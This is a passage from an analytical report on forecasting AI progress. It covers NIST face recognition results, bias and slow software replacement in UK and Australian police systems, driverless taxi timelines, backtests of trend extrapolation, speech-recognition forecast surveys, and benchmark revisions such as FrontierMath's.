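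Unusable records reduce the advantage of a better algorithm. Suppose 1% of an agency's records are unusable. An algorithm that misses 0.2% of people in the test would miss about 1.2% in use, and one that misses 2% would miss about 3%. The weaker algorithm misses ten times as many people in the test but only about two and a half times as many in use.

A forecaster can estimate the effect of worse cameras by comparing the same algorithms on two kinds of photograph. In the 2018 tests, Grother and colleagues found that searches with cheap webcam images missed two to three times as many people as searches with mugshots when the threshold was set to limit false positives. Miss rates at such thresholds halved every 18 to 22 months, so using the worse camera was like using software one and a half to three years older.

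NIST's tests are often criticized for missing the conditions of real use. London's Metropolitan Police and the South Wales Police had this concern. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they already knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, but they still worked with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to learn how it performed in operational environments.

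NIST's newer datasets are harder, with webcam, side-view and border photographs as well as more difficult mugshots. This answers much of the criticism about image quality. But the tests still leave out the people who review the results, so they cannot show how a complete system performs.

### What a test of Britain's police software found

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software behind these searches, version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, with a studio-style setup, a smartphone and ordinary digital cameras. The participants also took selfies. NPL then searched for the participants among about 180,000 images, most of which were real custody photographs.

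With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. The table shows the results when NPL applied a threshold, with false positives given as a share of searches for people not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
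| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches with photographs of Black women produced false positives about 100 times as often as searches with photographs of white women. The ratio falls to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, so it means little without the threshold. It is also imprecise, because the test included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women was close to zero, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

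Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created a different disparity. The software then found 99.0% of Asian men and only 83.0% of Black men. An average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to when an agency will accept a system, especially if the law requires similar performance for different groups.

The share of searches with a false positive also depends on the mix of people police search for. NPL had balanced its test by sex and ethnicity. When it reweighted the results to match arrest numbers, that share fell from 34% to 13% at a threshold of 0.70.

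The size of the database pushes the other way, since the real one is about 105 times as large. If every comparison carries the same small risk, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test becomes

1 − (1 − 0.002)^105 ≈ 19%.

This estimate is rough because the photographs and the people in them differ, but it shows that a threshold that produces almost no false positives in a test can still produce many in use.

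NPL's photographs were also much better than typical police images, with faces that were large, in focus and fully visible. A government *Summary* (2025) of the test says police usually search with images from sources such as security cameras, dashcams, doorbells and social media. It also says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. That figure comes from tests on NPL's photographs, so it doesn't measure accuracy in the field.

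### Evidence from police operations

Police records suggest how much the test may differ from ordinary use. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. At about 25,000 searches a month, that was a drop from 14,000 such searches to 3,500. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

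In NPL's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches. So either most of the leads that disappeared were false, or real police images score far lower than NPL's. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is closer to the truth, but in either case the test would be a poor guide to the value of a potential match.

Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist, has produced mixed results:

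- **London railways:** Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system made one false match and led directly to no arrests.
- **Croydon, south London:** Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits a trial of fixed cameras with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026.
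- **Western Australia:** Police claimed success after 900,000 scans in three months, according to McConvey (2026), in *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*.

The railway trial produced one false match in 500,000 scans, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-match rate of up to about one in 105,000. The trial can't be used to estimate the miss rate, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist passed the cameras. There may have been none, or the system may have missed them.

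Arrest counts have the same weakness, since they depend on the watchlist, the location and how officers respond. Croydon also had 10.5% less crime than the year before, but without a comparison with similar areas, we can't tell how much the cameras contributed. To measure misses, police could put volunteers on a test watchlist and record each time they walk past the cameras. If the system recognised them on 425 of 500 passes, the miss rate would be 15%, which a forecaster could compare with a laboratory result.

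### How old police software can be

The Police National Database is an unusually well-documented example of slow replacement. The dates in the table come from the government summary, the Home Office's announcement, Wilding and Boffey's reporting, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | The database gains face search |
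| 2020 | Cognitec releases version 5.5 |
| 2021 | The Home Office upgrades the face search |
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions independent tests |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias |
| December 2025 | The government publishes the results; Cognitec is selling version 5.9 |
| 2027 | Forces can begin to adopt a replacement from Idemia |

Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 found a sevenfold increase in correct matches after the 2021 upgrade. If both versions ran the same searches, the old one found at most one in seven of the people it should have found, a miss rate of at least 86%. NIST's leading mugshot results would have suggested a miss rate of a few per cent or less for this task. The age of the software and the quality of the images probably both contributed to the gap.

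The software lags behind the best available because of its supplier as well as its age. In June 2018, Cognitec's best algorithm missed about 1.3% of people on NIST's repeated test, which put it 2.8 years behind Microsoft. If Cognitec was equally far behind in 2020, version 5.5 was about as good as the best software of 2017. A force that still used it at the end of 2026 would be roughly nine years behind, about three because of the supplier and six because of the version's age.

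The expected replacement date has also slipped. In December 2025, the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use in 2026. In November 2026, it said forces could begin rolling out the algorithm in 2027. By then, more than two years will have passed since police chiefs learned of the bias.

Police in New South Wales, Australia, kept one system for even longer. Biometric Update's *NSW Police face questions on use of facial recognition algorithm from 2011* reports that the force never contracted for updates to the Cognitec software it had used since 2011. InnovationAus' *NSW Police turn off facial recognition in suspect ID system* reports that the force switched it off in February, when the software was about 14 years old.

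In 2018, the same force adapted FaceNet, an open-source design that Google researchers had developed in 2015, for its face recognition unit. The force's lag was therefore three years for one system and fourteen for another, so a single estimate of "police adoption lag" would describe neither well.

Journalists investigated these cases partly because the software was old or biased, so it is probably older on average than police software in general. A better estimate would need an inventory listing each system's supplier, version number and date of last update. Without one, a forecaster can use five to ten years as a plausible range for a neglected police system, but not as an average for all agencies.

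Missing updates also matters most when a supplier is improving quickly. In NIST's tests, Cognitec's false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024, a halving time of about three years. A customer who bought none of the updates would have missed a nearly fourfold improvement for that group, assuming Cognitec's products improved as much as the algorithms it sent to NIST.

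### Driverless cars after the 2007 challenge

Driverless cars took longer to reach the public than a new version of face recognition software does, because companies had to turn a demonstration into a transport service. In 2009 Google began the driverless car project that later became the company Waymo, and it hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams from DARPA's races.

| Date | Milestone | Years since the 2007 challenge |
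| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2018 | Waymo begins charging passengers near Phoenix, Arizona, generally with a safety driver in the car | 11 |
| October 2020 | Waymo offers rides without a safety driver to the general public there | 13 |
| August 2023 | California lets Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours | 16 |
| February 2026 | Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas | 18 |

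Baidu also runs driverless taxis in several Chinese cities. By 2026, paid driverless travel was an established service in some places, but people still drove the vast majority of taxis. Any date in the table could be a defensible answer to a 2007 question about when driverless taxis would "arrive". The lag is well defined only if the question specifies whether passengers must pay, whether a safety driver may be present and how much of the market the service must cover.

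Much of the work after 2007 concerned rare events. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles of driving. A driverless fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 240 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse. The six vehicles that finished the 2007 challenge drove about 360 miles in total. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but these are only indirect evidence about deaths.

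A single failure can also set a company back by years. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding. A forecast for one company should therefore allow for a sudden exit, even if the technology keeps improving.

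### Why adoption takes so long

Agencies often replace software when a contract ends, regardless of how much the best systems have improved. iTnews' *TfNSW begins hunt for new driver licence facial recognition system* reports that the transport agency in New South Wales began looking for a new system a year before its contract with NEC expired. Contract dates can therefore predict an upgrade better than the latest NIST score.

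Careful purchasing also delays the adoption of better software. A second government *Summary* (2025) explains that the Home Office chose Idemia in an open competition, based partly on how each algorithm performed in the Home Office's own test environment. NPL then tested the chosen algorithm for accuracy and bias, and the Home Office planned an operational test before the rollout. These steps reduce the risk of buying a system that works well only on NIST's photographs.

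**Integration.** Face recognition software converts each photograph into a template, a compact set of numbers in a format specific to the developer. An agency that changes supplier must therefore process its whole database again. In 2018 the algorithms took between 0.05 seconds and about one second per photograph on a single processor core. At one second each, 19 million photographs would take 220 days on one core or just over two days on 100 cores, so computing time is unlikely to explain a delay of several years.

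Connecting the new software to old police systems may take much longer. The agency also has to choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.80 from one algorithm has no fixed relation to a score of 0.80 from another. It then has to retrain staff and check that the new threshold produces a manageable number of candidates.

Weak management can delay the replacement of systems already known to be obsolete. The Audit Office of NSW's *Upgrades to core policing technology* found that the state's police had known for more than a decade that core systems were at or past the end of their useful life. The force had documented the risks in a 2018 business case, but delays to the replacement programme left them unaddressed. The audit concerned general police computing, so it does not explain why the force kept its 2011 face recognition software.

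**Cost and incentives.** The New South Wales police minister confirmed that Cognitec had released numerous updates and that the force had not bought them, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec's facial recognition*. Users may also prefer a setting that an outside tester considers worse. British forces wanted the lower threshold back because they could see the leads they had lost, while the harm from false leads fell partly on the people they wrongly suspected.

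Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned about the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. Earlier disclosure might have put more pressure on the Home Office to replace the software.

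In November 2026, the Home Office announced a new watchdog and said that law enforcement technologies must undergo independent tests for bias. The testing requirement could slow upgrades if each new version needs its own test, or speed up replacement by making old versions harder to justify. The effect may depend on whether the rules apply to software already in use or only to new purchases.

**Liability and rare failures.** A company that removes the driver from a car takes on much of the driver's responsibility. A search tool for detectives carries less of this risk if a trained person checks every candidate, though a careless check can still harm an innocent person. All else equal, lags are likely to be longer where a system acts without review and its mistakes are hard to reverse.

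### When adoption is quick

Developers can adopt a new method much faster than their customers. In 2018, Patrick Grother of NIST said developers had moved wholesale to convolutional neural networks within five years. Each developer could replace its algorithm without waiting for a public contract, and NIST's rankings gave it a commercial reason to do so quickly.

New methods reached text search even faster. By October 2019, about a year after releasing BERT, Google was using it for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google owned both the model and the search engine, could test changes on a small share of traffic, and could reverse them if results got worse. A bad search result also usually wastes only a little of the user's time.

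A lag of about a year is therefore plausible for a web service whose owner develops the technology. The lag was three years for the open-source face recognition system in New South Wales, even though it had no supplier's upgrade schedule to wait for, and more than a decade for driverless taxis. Forecasters can narrow these ranges by asking who controls the update, when the current contract ends, how much testing the law requires and what happens after a mistake. A new leading score does not change those answers by itself, but a large enough improvement can give an agency a reason to replace its system early.

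## Extrapolating a series and testing the forecast

A forecast of when agencies will adopt better systems depends partly on how good the best systems will be. The simplest way to estimate this is to extend the trend in past scores. This method would have produced some very accurate forecasts of NIST's face recognition results and one that was wrong by a factor of sixteen.

### Fixing the question and fitting the trend

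The forecaster should first write a question that somebody else could settle later without having to interpret it. For example, it could ask for the lowest share of searches in which any algorithm fails to rank the right person first when NIST searches 12 million mugshots, one per person, as given in the last report before the end of 2029. "How accurate will face recognition be in 2029?" is too vague. The question also needs a rule for how to settle it if NIST changes the photographs or ends the test. A loose paraphrase can change the question's meaning, as with Congress's goal for unmanned vehicles.

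The next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the error rate, because an error that falls by a constant percentage each year follows a straight line on that scale. The forecaster should then repeat the fit with an error floor:

future error = floor + removable error today × 2^(−years ahead ÷ halving time).

The floor can change the forecast a lot. NIST reported that the failure rate fell twentyfold between 2014 and 2018, from 4% to 0.2%. Without a floor, another twentyfold fall would give 0.01% in 2022. But Grother and colleagues noted in 2018 that the best algorithms failed to put the right person among the top 50 candidates about as often as clerical errors mislabelled the photographs. The leading algorithm failed in this way in 0.06% of searches. If 0.06% is the floor, the removable error fell from 3.94% to 0.14%, a factor of 28. Another 28-fold fall would leave 0.005% above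 the floor, making the forecast for 2022 0.065%.

The 0.06% comes from newer photographs than the other two figures, so this is only a rough correction. Two results are not enough to estimate a floor, because the curve has three unknowns. Even with five or six results, a fitted floor is usually unreliable unless the scores have already begun to flatten. It is better to estimate the floor separately, for example by relabelling a sample of errors.

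### Why the interval widens

A forecast also needs an interval. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive one by treating the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The next year starts from the resulting cost, so one unusually good year shifts the whole future path. In an ordinary regression, each shock is temporary, and the next result is predicted to fall back on the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

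Its uncertainty has two sources. Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of s. Over h years, they add up to a variance of s² × h. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only n yearly changes, which gives that estimate a variance of s² ÷ n. The forecast applies the drift h times, so this mistake contributes s² × h² ÷ n. Together,

standard error of the logarithm = s × √(h + h² ÷ n).

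The table applies this to an invented error rate that has halved every two years for eight years and is now 2%. The shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2, or roughly 20% up or down in a typical year.

| Years ahead | From future shocks (h) | From the estimated drift (h² ÷ n) | Central forecast | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.4% | 0.86% to 2.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.47% to 2.1% |
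| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50% | 0.16% to 1.6% |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.13% | 0.02% to 0.83% |

Eight years ahead, the top of the interval is more than forty times the bottom. The forecast period is then as long as the record, and uncertainty about the drift contributes as much to the interval's width as the shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts from every possible past date, each using only five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicts. However, the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce, because good years tended to follow good years. Allowing for this widens the interval by about 40% on the logarithmic scale, so the four-year interval in the table would become roughly 0.1% to 2.6%.

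Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the most that could be tested properly with the data. Over horizons of more than 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The method uses only the first and last results to estimate the drift, so an odd final round can distort the whole forecast.

These series measure costs, and error rates may behave differently. Mislabelled photographs can stop a measured error rate from falling, and evaluators can replace a test with a harder one. Prices have neither problem. Many evaluation series also have only three or four comparable results, too few to estimate the size of the shocks. A forecaster can borrow an estimate from other technologies but should treat the width of the resulting interval as a minimum.

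### Backtesting the face recognition record

According to NIST's summary, 5% of face searches failed in 2010 and 4% in 2014. Extrapolating that one-fifth decline over the next four years would have given a forecast of 3.2% for 2018. The actual rate was 0.2%, so the forecast would have been 16 times the actual rate.

Adding an interval to the forecast would not have helped much. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their fitted relationship suggests that progress this slow has shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Even when widened to allow for correlated shocks, the 95% interval for 2018 runs from about 2% to 5%, and the actual result was a tenth of the lower limit.

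Choosing better data would not have improved the forecast much either. Among developers that entered both earlier rounds, the fastest-improving had a halving time of 7.7 years. Applying that rate to the more precise October 2013 figure of 4.1% gives a forecast of 2.7% for June 2018. The best algorithm missed 0.23% on the exact repeat of the test.

The forecast of 0.01% for 2022 cannot be tested as cleanly, because NIST's later reports use different photographs and larger databases. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* also describes later rankings that use a threshold allowing three false positives per thousand searches, whereas the forecast is for the top candidate with no threshold.

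A fairer test applies the same rate of progress to the newer mugshots and stops in early 2021. For June 2018, Grother and colleagues report that the leading algorithm had a miss rate of 0.19% when the database held all of each person's photographs, and a corrected rate of 0.27% when it held only the latest one. With a twentyfold improvement every four years, the rate would fall to about 0.03% by February 2021. They reported the best rate then as "approaching 0.1%", roughly three or four times the forecast. That figure is imprecise, since NIST had used the same phrase in 2019 and later removed unsuitable images from the test. With the floor of 0.06%, the forecast would have been 0.07% to 0.08%, much closer to the reported rate.

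The trend held up much better at a strict threshold. When NIST allowed one false positive per thousand searches of 12 million people, the best algorithm of June 2018 missed 10.5% after correction. The miss rate at this threshold had been halving every 22 months, which predicts 3.8% for February 2021. The two best algorithms that month missed between 3% and 5%.

The table adds two backtests from the verification series on visa photographs. The last column gives the forecast assuming no progress.

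| Made in | Measure | Target date | Trend forecast | Outcome | No-change forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | Verification, 1 false match in 1,000 | 2006 | 9% | 2.6% | 20% |
| 2006 | Verification, 1 false match in 1,000 | 2010 | 0.34% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 2014 | Search, top candidate | 2018 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 2018 | Search, top candidate | Early 2021 | 0.03% to 0.04% | About 0.1% | 0.19% to 0.27% |
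| 2018 | Search, 1 false positive in 1,000 | Early 2021 | 3.8% | 3% to 5% | 10.5% |

The trend beat the no-change forecast in four cases out of five, but only barely in 2014. It did worse in the fourth row, where the error rate was already close to its floor. Five overlapping backtests from one technology are too few to estimate how often the method works. The first is doubtful because it uses the 1997 result, which comes from different photographs. The table omits the 1993 verification result because it comes from a later reconstruction that a forecaster in 1997 may not have had.

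The fifth row is not a good reason to extend that trend indefinitely. In 2021, miss rates rose steeply when NIST allowed fewer than about one false positive in 400 searches. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, attributes the difficulty at strict thresholds to twins, siblings and people who appear in the database under two identities, a problem that better software cannot correct.

### How past forecasts turned out

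Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield has asked speech researchers for forecasts every six years since 1997, at a workshop on speech recognition. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports all five surveys. Respondents read a list of statements and gave the year they expected each to come true, or answered "never". The table gives the median years for some of the statements, with the share of "never" answers in brackets. Hidden Markov models are the statistical method that speech recognisers had long used to model sounds.

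| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 (0%) | 2010 (15%) | 2015 (6%) | 2016 (3%) | 2020 (0%) |
| Most automated phone systems accept more than spoken digits | 2002 (3%) | 2008 (2%) | 2015 (2%) | 2018 (2%) | 2021 (0%) |
| Booking flights by voice over the telephone is the norm | 2007 (5%) | 2010 (14%) | 2022 (37%) | 2032 (41%) | 2030 (5%) |
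| Accuracy equals that of the average human transcriber | 2020 (9%) | 2030 (19%) | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Most recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | | 2040 (41%) | 2033 (29%) | 2025 (9%) | 2025 (0%) |

The 1997 group was far too optimistic about everyday use. It expected most new PCs to have dictation within three years, but the median answer in 2021 put that milestone in 2020. Automated phone systems had a similar delay.

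The same group did well at forecasting transcription accuracy. Its median of 2020 for human-level transcription falls between Microsoft's disputed claim of parity in 2016 and the 2022 study in which a research system beat ordinary commercial transcribers on corrected Switchboard recordings. However, the statement does not specify the kind of speech, and the 2021 respondents still did not expect human-level transcription until 2030.

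Forecasts became more pessimistic during the stall in speech recognition. For the twelve statements that appeared in every survey, the median answer was 13 years ahead in 1997, 17 in 2003 and 19 in 2009, while the share of "never" answers rose from 17% to 28%. Pessimism peaked a few years before neural networks restarted progress. By 2021 the median had fallen to 9 years and the "never" share to 2%, but only 21 people responded, compared with 127 in 2009. The 2009 survey found no correlation between respondents' optimism and their years of experience.

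Decisions about what to publish can also distort the record of expert opinion. The workshop considered the 1997 answers so negative that it decided not to publish them, partly because of how funding agencies might react. They appeared in 2005 with the 2003 results.

From 2003, the surveys also included predictions by Ray Kurzweil, who invented speech software and is known for forecasts based on exponential growth in computing. He had expected that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking, but the median answer in the 2021 survey was 2050. Industry forecasts can be just as wrong, and consistently in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

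At least two published forecasts drew on results from NIST's speech tests. In his 2010 essay *Rest in Peas*, Robert Fortner used NIST's chart to argue that accuracy had levelled off at 80% in 2001 and that the field's approach had reached a dead end. He wrote, "Progress in conversational speech recognition accuracy has clearly halted", and thought this undermined the expectation that artificial intelligence would soon arrive.

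Fortner's pessimism looked justified until about 2014, when telephone transcription started improving again after a stall. He was partly right that the existing approach was exhausted, since neural networks took over much of the work, but he wrongly assumed that progress would end with it. He also gave no date, so nobody could say when his forecast had failed.

IBM's researchers made the other forecast in 2015, predicting human-level accuracy on Switchboard within a decade, and it came true by most measures. No comparable forecast based on TREC scores seems to exist. The flat trend line in the 2019 survey of Robust04 results would have been a poor forecast, but the survey presented it as a description of the past.

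### What can go wrong, and how to check

The face search forecast for 2018 failed because of a structural break, the industry's adoption of neural networks. Farmer and Lafond argue that such breaks are not large or common enough to make technological forecasting useless, and the errors they measured include the effects of several breaks. But an average over 53 technologies is little help to someone forecasting only one.

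Progress on related tasks can provide a warning. Verification errors halved every 15 or 16 months between 2002 and 2010. Applying that pace to the 2013 search result gives about 0.34% for June 2018, close to the actual 0.23%. The match is partly luck, since verification reached that pace with older methods. Still, a forecaster in 2014 could have given some weight to a fast scenario. Neural networks had already improved speech recognition, and *DeepFace*, published by Facebook researchers that year, described a network close to human performance in face verification.

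The breaks in speech, faces and text retrieval all followed the spread of deep neural networks. They are closer to one event than to three independent ones, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how often breaks happen.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. That suits their purpose, but they chose using each technology's full record, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. Their forecast intervals may therefore be too narrow for a technology that might stop improving.

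The remedy is to list every relevant series before looking at the scores. For NIST, the list should include meeting transcription. With head-worn microphones, the best error rate fell by about a fifth in 2005, to 25.9%. Two more years at that pace would have brought it to about 16% in 2007, but it was 25.7%.

Organisers often drop a test once systems do well on it. The record then lacks the later years, when progress might have slowed near the error floor. Sometimes they drop a test because it takes too much computing. By the end of 2020, NIST had suspended searches of mugshot databases that held several photographs per person for this reason. It had also removed algorithms from before June 2018 from its current tables, though they remain in archived editions. Forecasters should save the tables they use, record why each series ended, and look for results from later systems on the old test.

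One can estimate how much a larger field alone improves the best score by assuming that the logarithms of developers' error rates follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 8 developers is then 1.42 standard deviations better than the typical developer, the best of 16 is 1.77 better, and the best of 40 is 2.16 better. In June 2018 the leader's error rate was 0.23% and the median developer's was about 2%, which implies that the natural logarithms of the error rates had a standard deviation of about 1.

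With that spread, growth from 16 to 40 entrants would have cut the best error rate by about a third, a small part of the eighteenfold fall between 2013 and 2018. Growth from 8 to 16 would have cut it by 29%, more than the 20% fall (from 5% to 4%) in NIST's summary, so the slow period may have involved even less technical progress than it seems. To check for this effect, a forecaster can follow the median entry, or draw random groups of 16 from the 40 later entrants and average their best results. New entrants may join because they have a better method, so neither check is perfect.

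Developers improve what a popular benchmark rewards. Early work on neural networks for face recognition often used *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a public collection of photographs. Grother and colleagues considered its task easy because it tolerates many false matches, whereas a passport office can tolerate very few. NIST keeps its test photographs private, so developers can't tune their algorithms directly to them, but they can still concentrate on good frontal portraits.

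One check is to run the same algorithms on inputs they were not designed for. In 2020 NIST added photographs from kiosks that resemble cash machines, with many faces tilted down or partly outside the frame. Even the more accurate algorithms often failed in over 20% of searches, while the best rate on mugshots was near 0.1%. A forecast based on mugshots should not be applied to face recognition in general.

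### Trends or inputs

Forecasters can also model what drives a trend instead of extending it over time. Under Wright's law, the best-known model of this kind, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. For AI, the drivers might be training data and computing power.

Researchers who have compared the two approaches have found no clear winner. Farmer and Lafond describe a 2013 study of a similar set of technologies as roughly a tie between Wright's law and the time trend. A summary in *Technological Parasitism* (2019) ranks Wright's law first and the time trend close behind. A close result is unsurprising because the two make the same forecast whenever the input grows at a steady rate. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by 20% every three years. The forecasts differ only when growth in the input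 speeds up or slows down.

A time trend is easier to use because it needs only past scores. An input model also needs a forecast of the inputs, which may be just as uncertain. The effect of an input also depends on the method that uses it. Fortner pointed out that the text available for training speech recognisers grew from about a million words in the 1980s to a trillion in 2006, yet accuracy stopped improving. Conversely, a model fitted to the oldest speaker recognition methods would have underestimated how much neural networks could gain from more recordings.

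Input models are most useful for testing whether a trend can continue. Training sets in face recognition research grew about a thousandfold, to around 10 million people, while the best error rate in NIST's searches fell eighteenfold. If the additional people caused the whole improvement, each doubling of the number of people cut errors by about 25%. Another eighteenfold improvement by the same route would require photographs of 10 billion people, more than are alive. This calculation overstates the importance of adding people, because better network designs also contributed and developers can collect more photographs of each person. Still, a forecaster who used an input model to extend the trend in 2018 would have had to explain where the next improvement would come from, which isn't necessary when simply extending a line through past scores.

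## Deciding whether the record applies to general-purpose models

The forecasts tested so far concern systems built for one task. Most forecasts of AI progress are now about general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which write, program, answer questions and solve mathematical problems. Applying the older record to them requires an argument by analogy:

1. NIST, TREC and DARPA measured progress in AI.
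2. Current systems resemble the ones they tested in the relevant respects.
3. The old rates, plateaus and lags therefore inform forecasts about current systems.

The first premise holds if the forecaster has corrected for changes in the tests, though it covers only progress at specific tasks. The second is harder to judge because the relevant respects depend on what the forecaster wants to carry over. A rate of progress depends on methods, data and money, while an apparent plateau may depend only on how people build and score tests, so the analogy can fail for rates and still hold for plateaus. An adoption lag depends largely on who controls the updates.

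### How general-purpose models differ

Teams in NIST's speaker evaluations built systems for that task, and their progress had no direct effect on text search. Deep neural networks transformed speech recognition, face recognition and text retrieval years apart, so a jump in one field could warn forecasters in the others. A new general-purpose model can raise the best scores in many fields on the same day. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on a test of research mathematics, 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. With general-purpose models, forecasters may not get that warning, and the same forecasting error is likely to affect many fields at once.

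Progress is still uneven across fields. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But in software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167.

The money involved has also grown greatly. The seven finalists in DARPA's 2025 cyber challenge together spent $359,000 on computing in the final. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. If rising budgets caused part of the recent progress, that part will slow when budgets stop rising. Stewart also reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or by half every 3.3 months. High running costs are therefore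 unlikely to delay adoption for long, although contracts, testing and liability still can.

Tests also stop being useful sooner. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models score above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, so these tests leave little room to measure further progress. The paper introduces a harder test in response.

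### FrontierMath before and after its revision

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it opened in July 2025. The best score was then about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

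The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Two of the remaining 43 are public and the other 41 count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41.

The revision can explain only part of the rise. At launch, all the models together had solved three problems. If the 19 flawed problems were all among the 48 private ones, and no model could have got credit for them, the best launch score would have been at most 3 out of 29 sound problems, or 10%. If the best launch model had also solved all 12 of the problems that Epoch later corrected, but lost the points because the answer key was wrong, it would have deserved at most 15 out of 41, or 37%. Solving all 12 is implausible for a model that solved so few of the others, and even 37% is far below 97.6%.

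The test conditions changed too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models were exceeding it more often. Epoch then reran only some recent, high-scoring models. Technical failures also affected some early results, including the 2% that xAI's Grok 4 scored in July 2025, when connection errors occurred on 8 of the 48 problems. Running a model from July 2025 on the corrected problems with the higher limit would separate these effects from real progress, as frozen systems did in speaker recognition.

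The two scores are also a poor basis for estimating a rate of improvement. The failure rate fell from about 95% to 2.4% in 14 months, which means it halved every 2.6 months on average. But the 2.4% reflects a single failure, and a second would have made the halving time 3.3 months.

Epoch AI has already added harder tests. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. A forecaster who followed only the newest test would see the best score fall from 97.6% to 3%, even though the same model achieved both scores.

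AI systems had solved several well-known open problems by then, including the unit distance conjecture, which one disproved in May 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that announcements of such results do not form a series, because developers don't list the problems their models failed to solve and often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and the amount of human help.

### Measurement problems that persist

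**Wrong answers in the answer key.** In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

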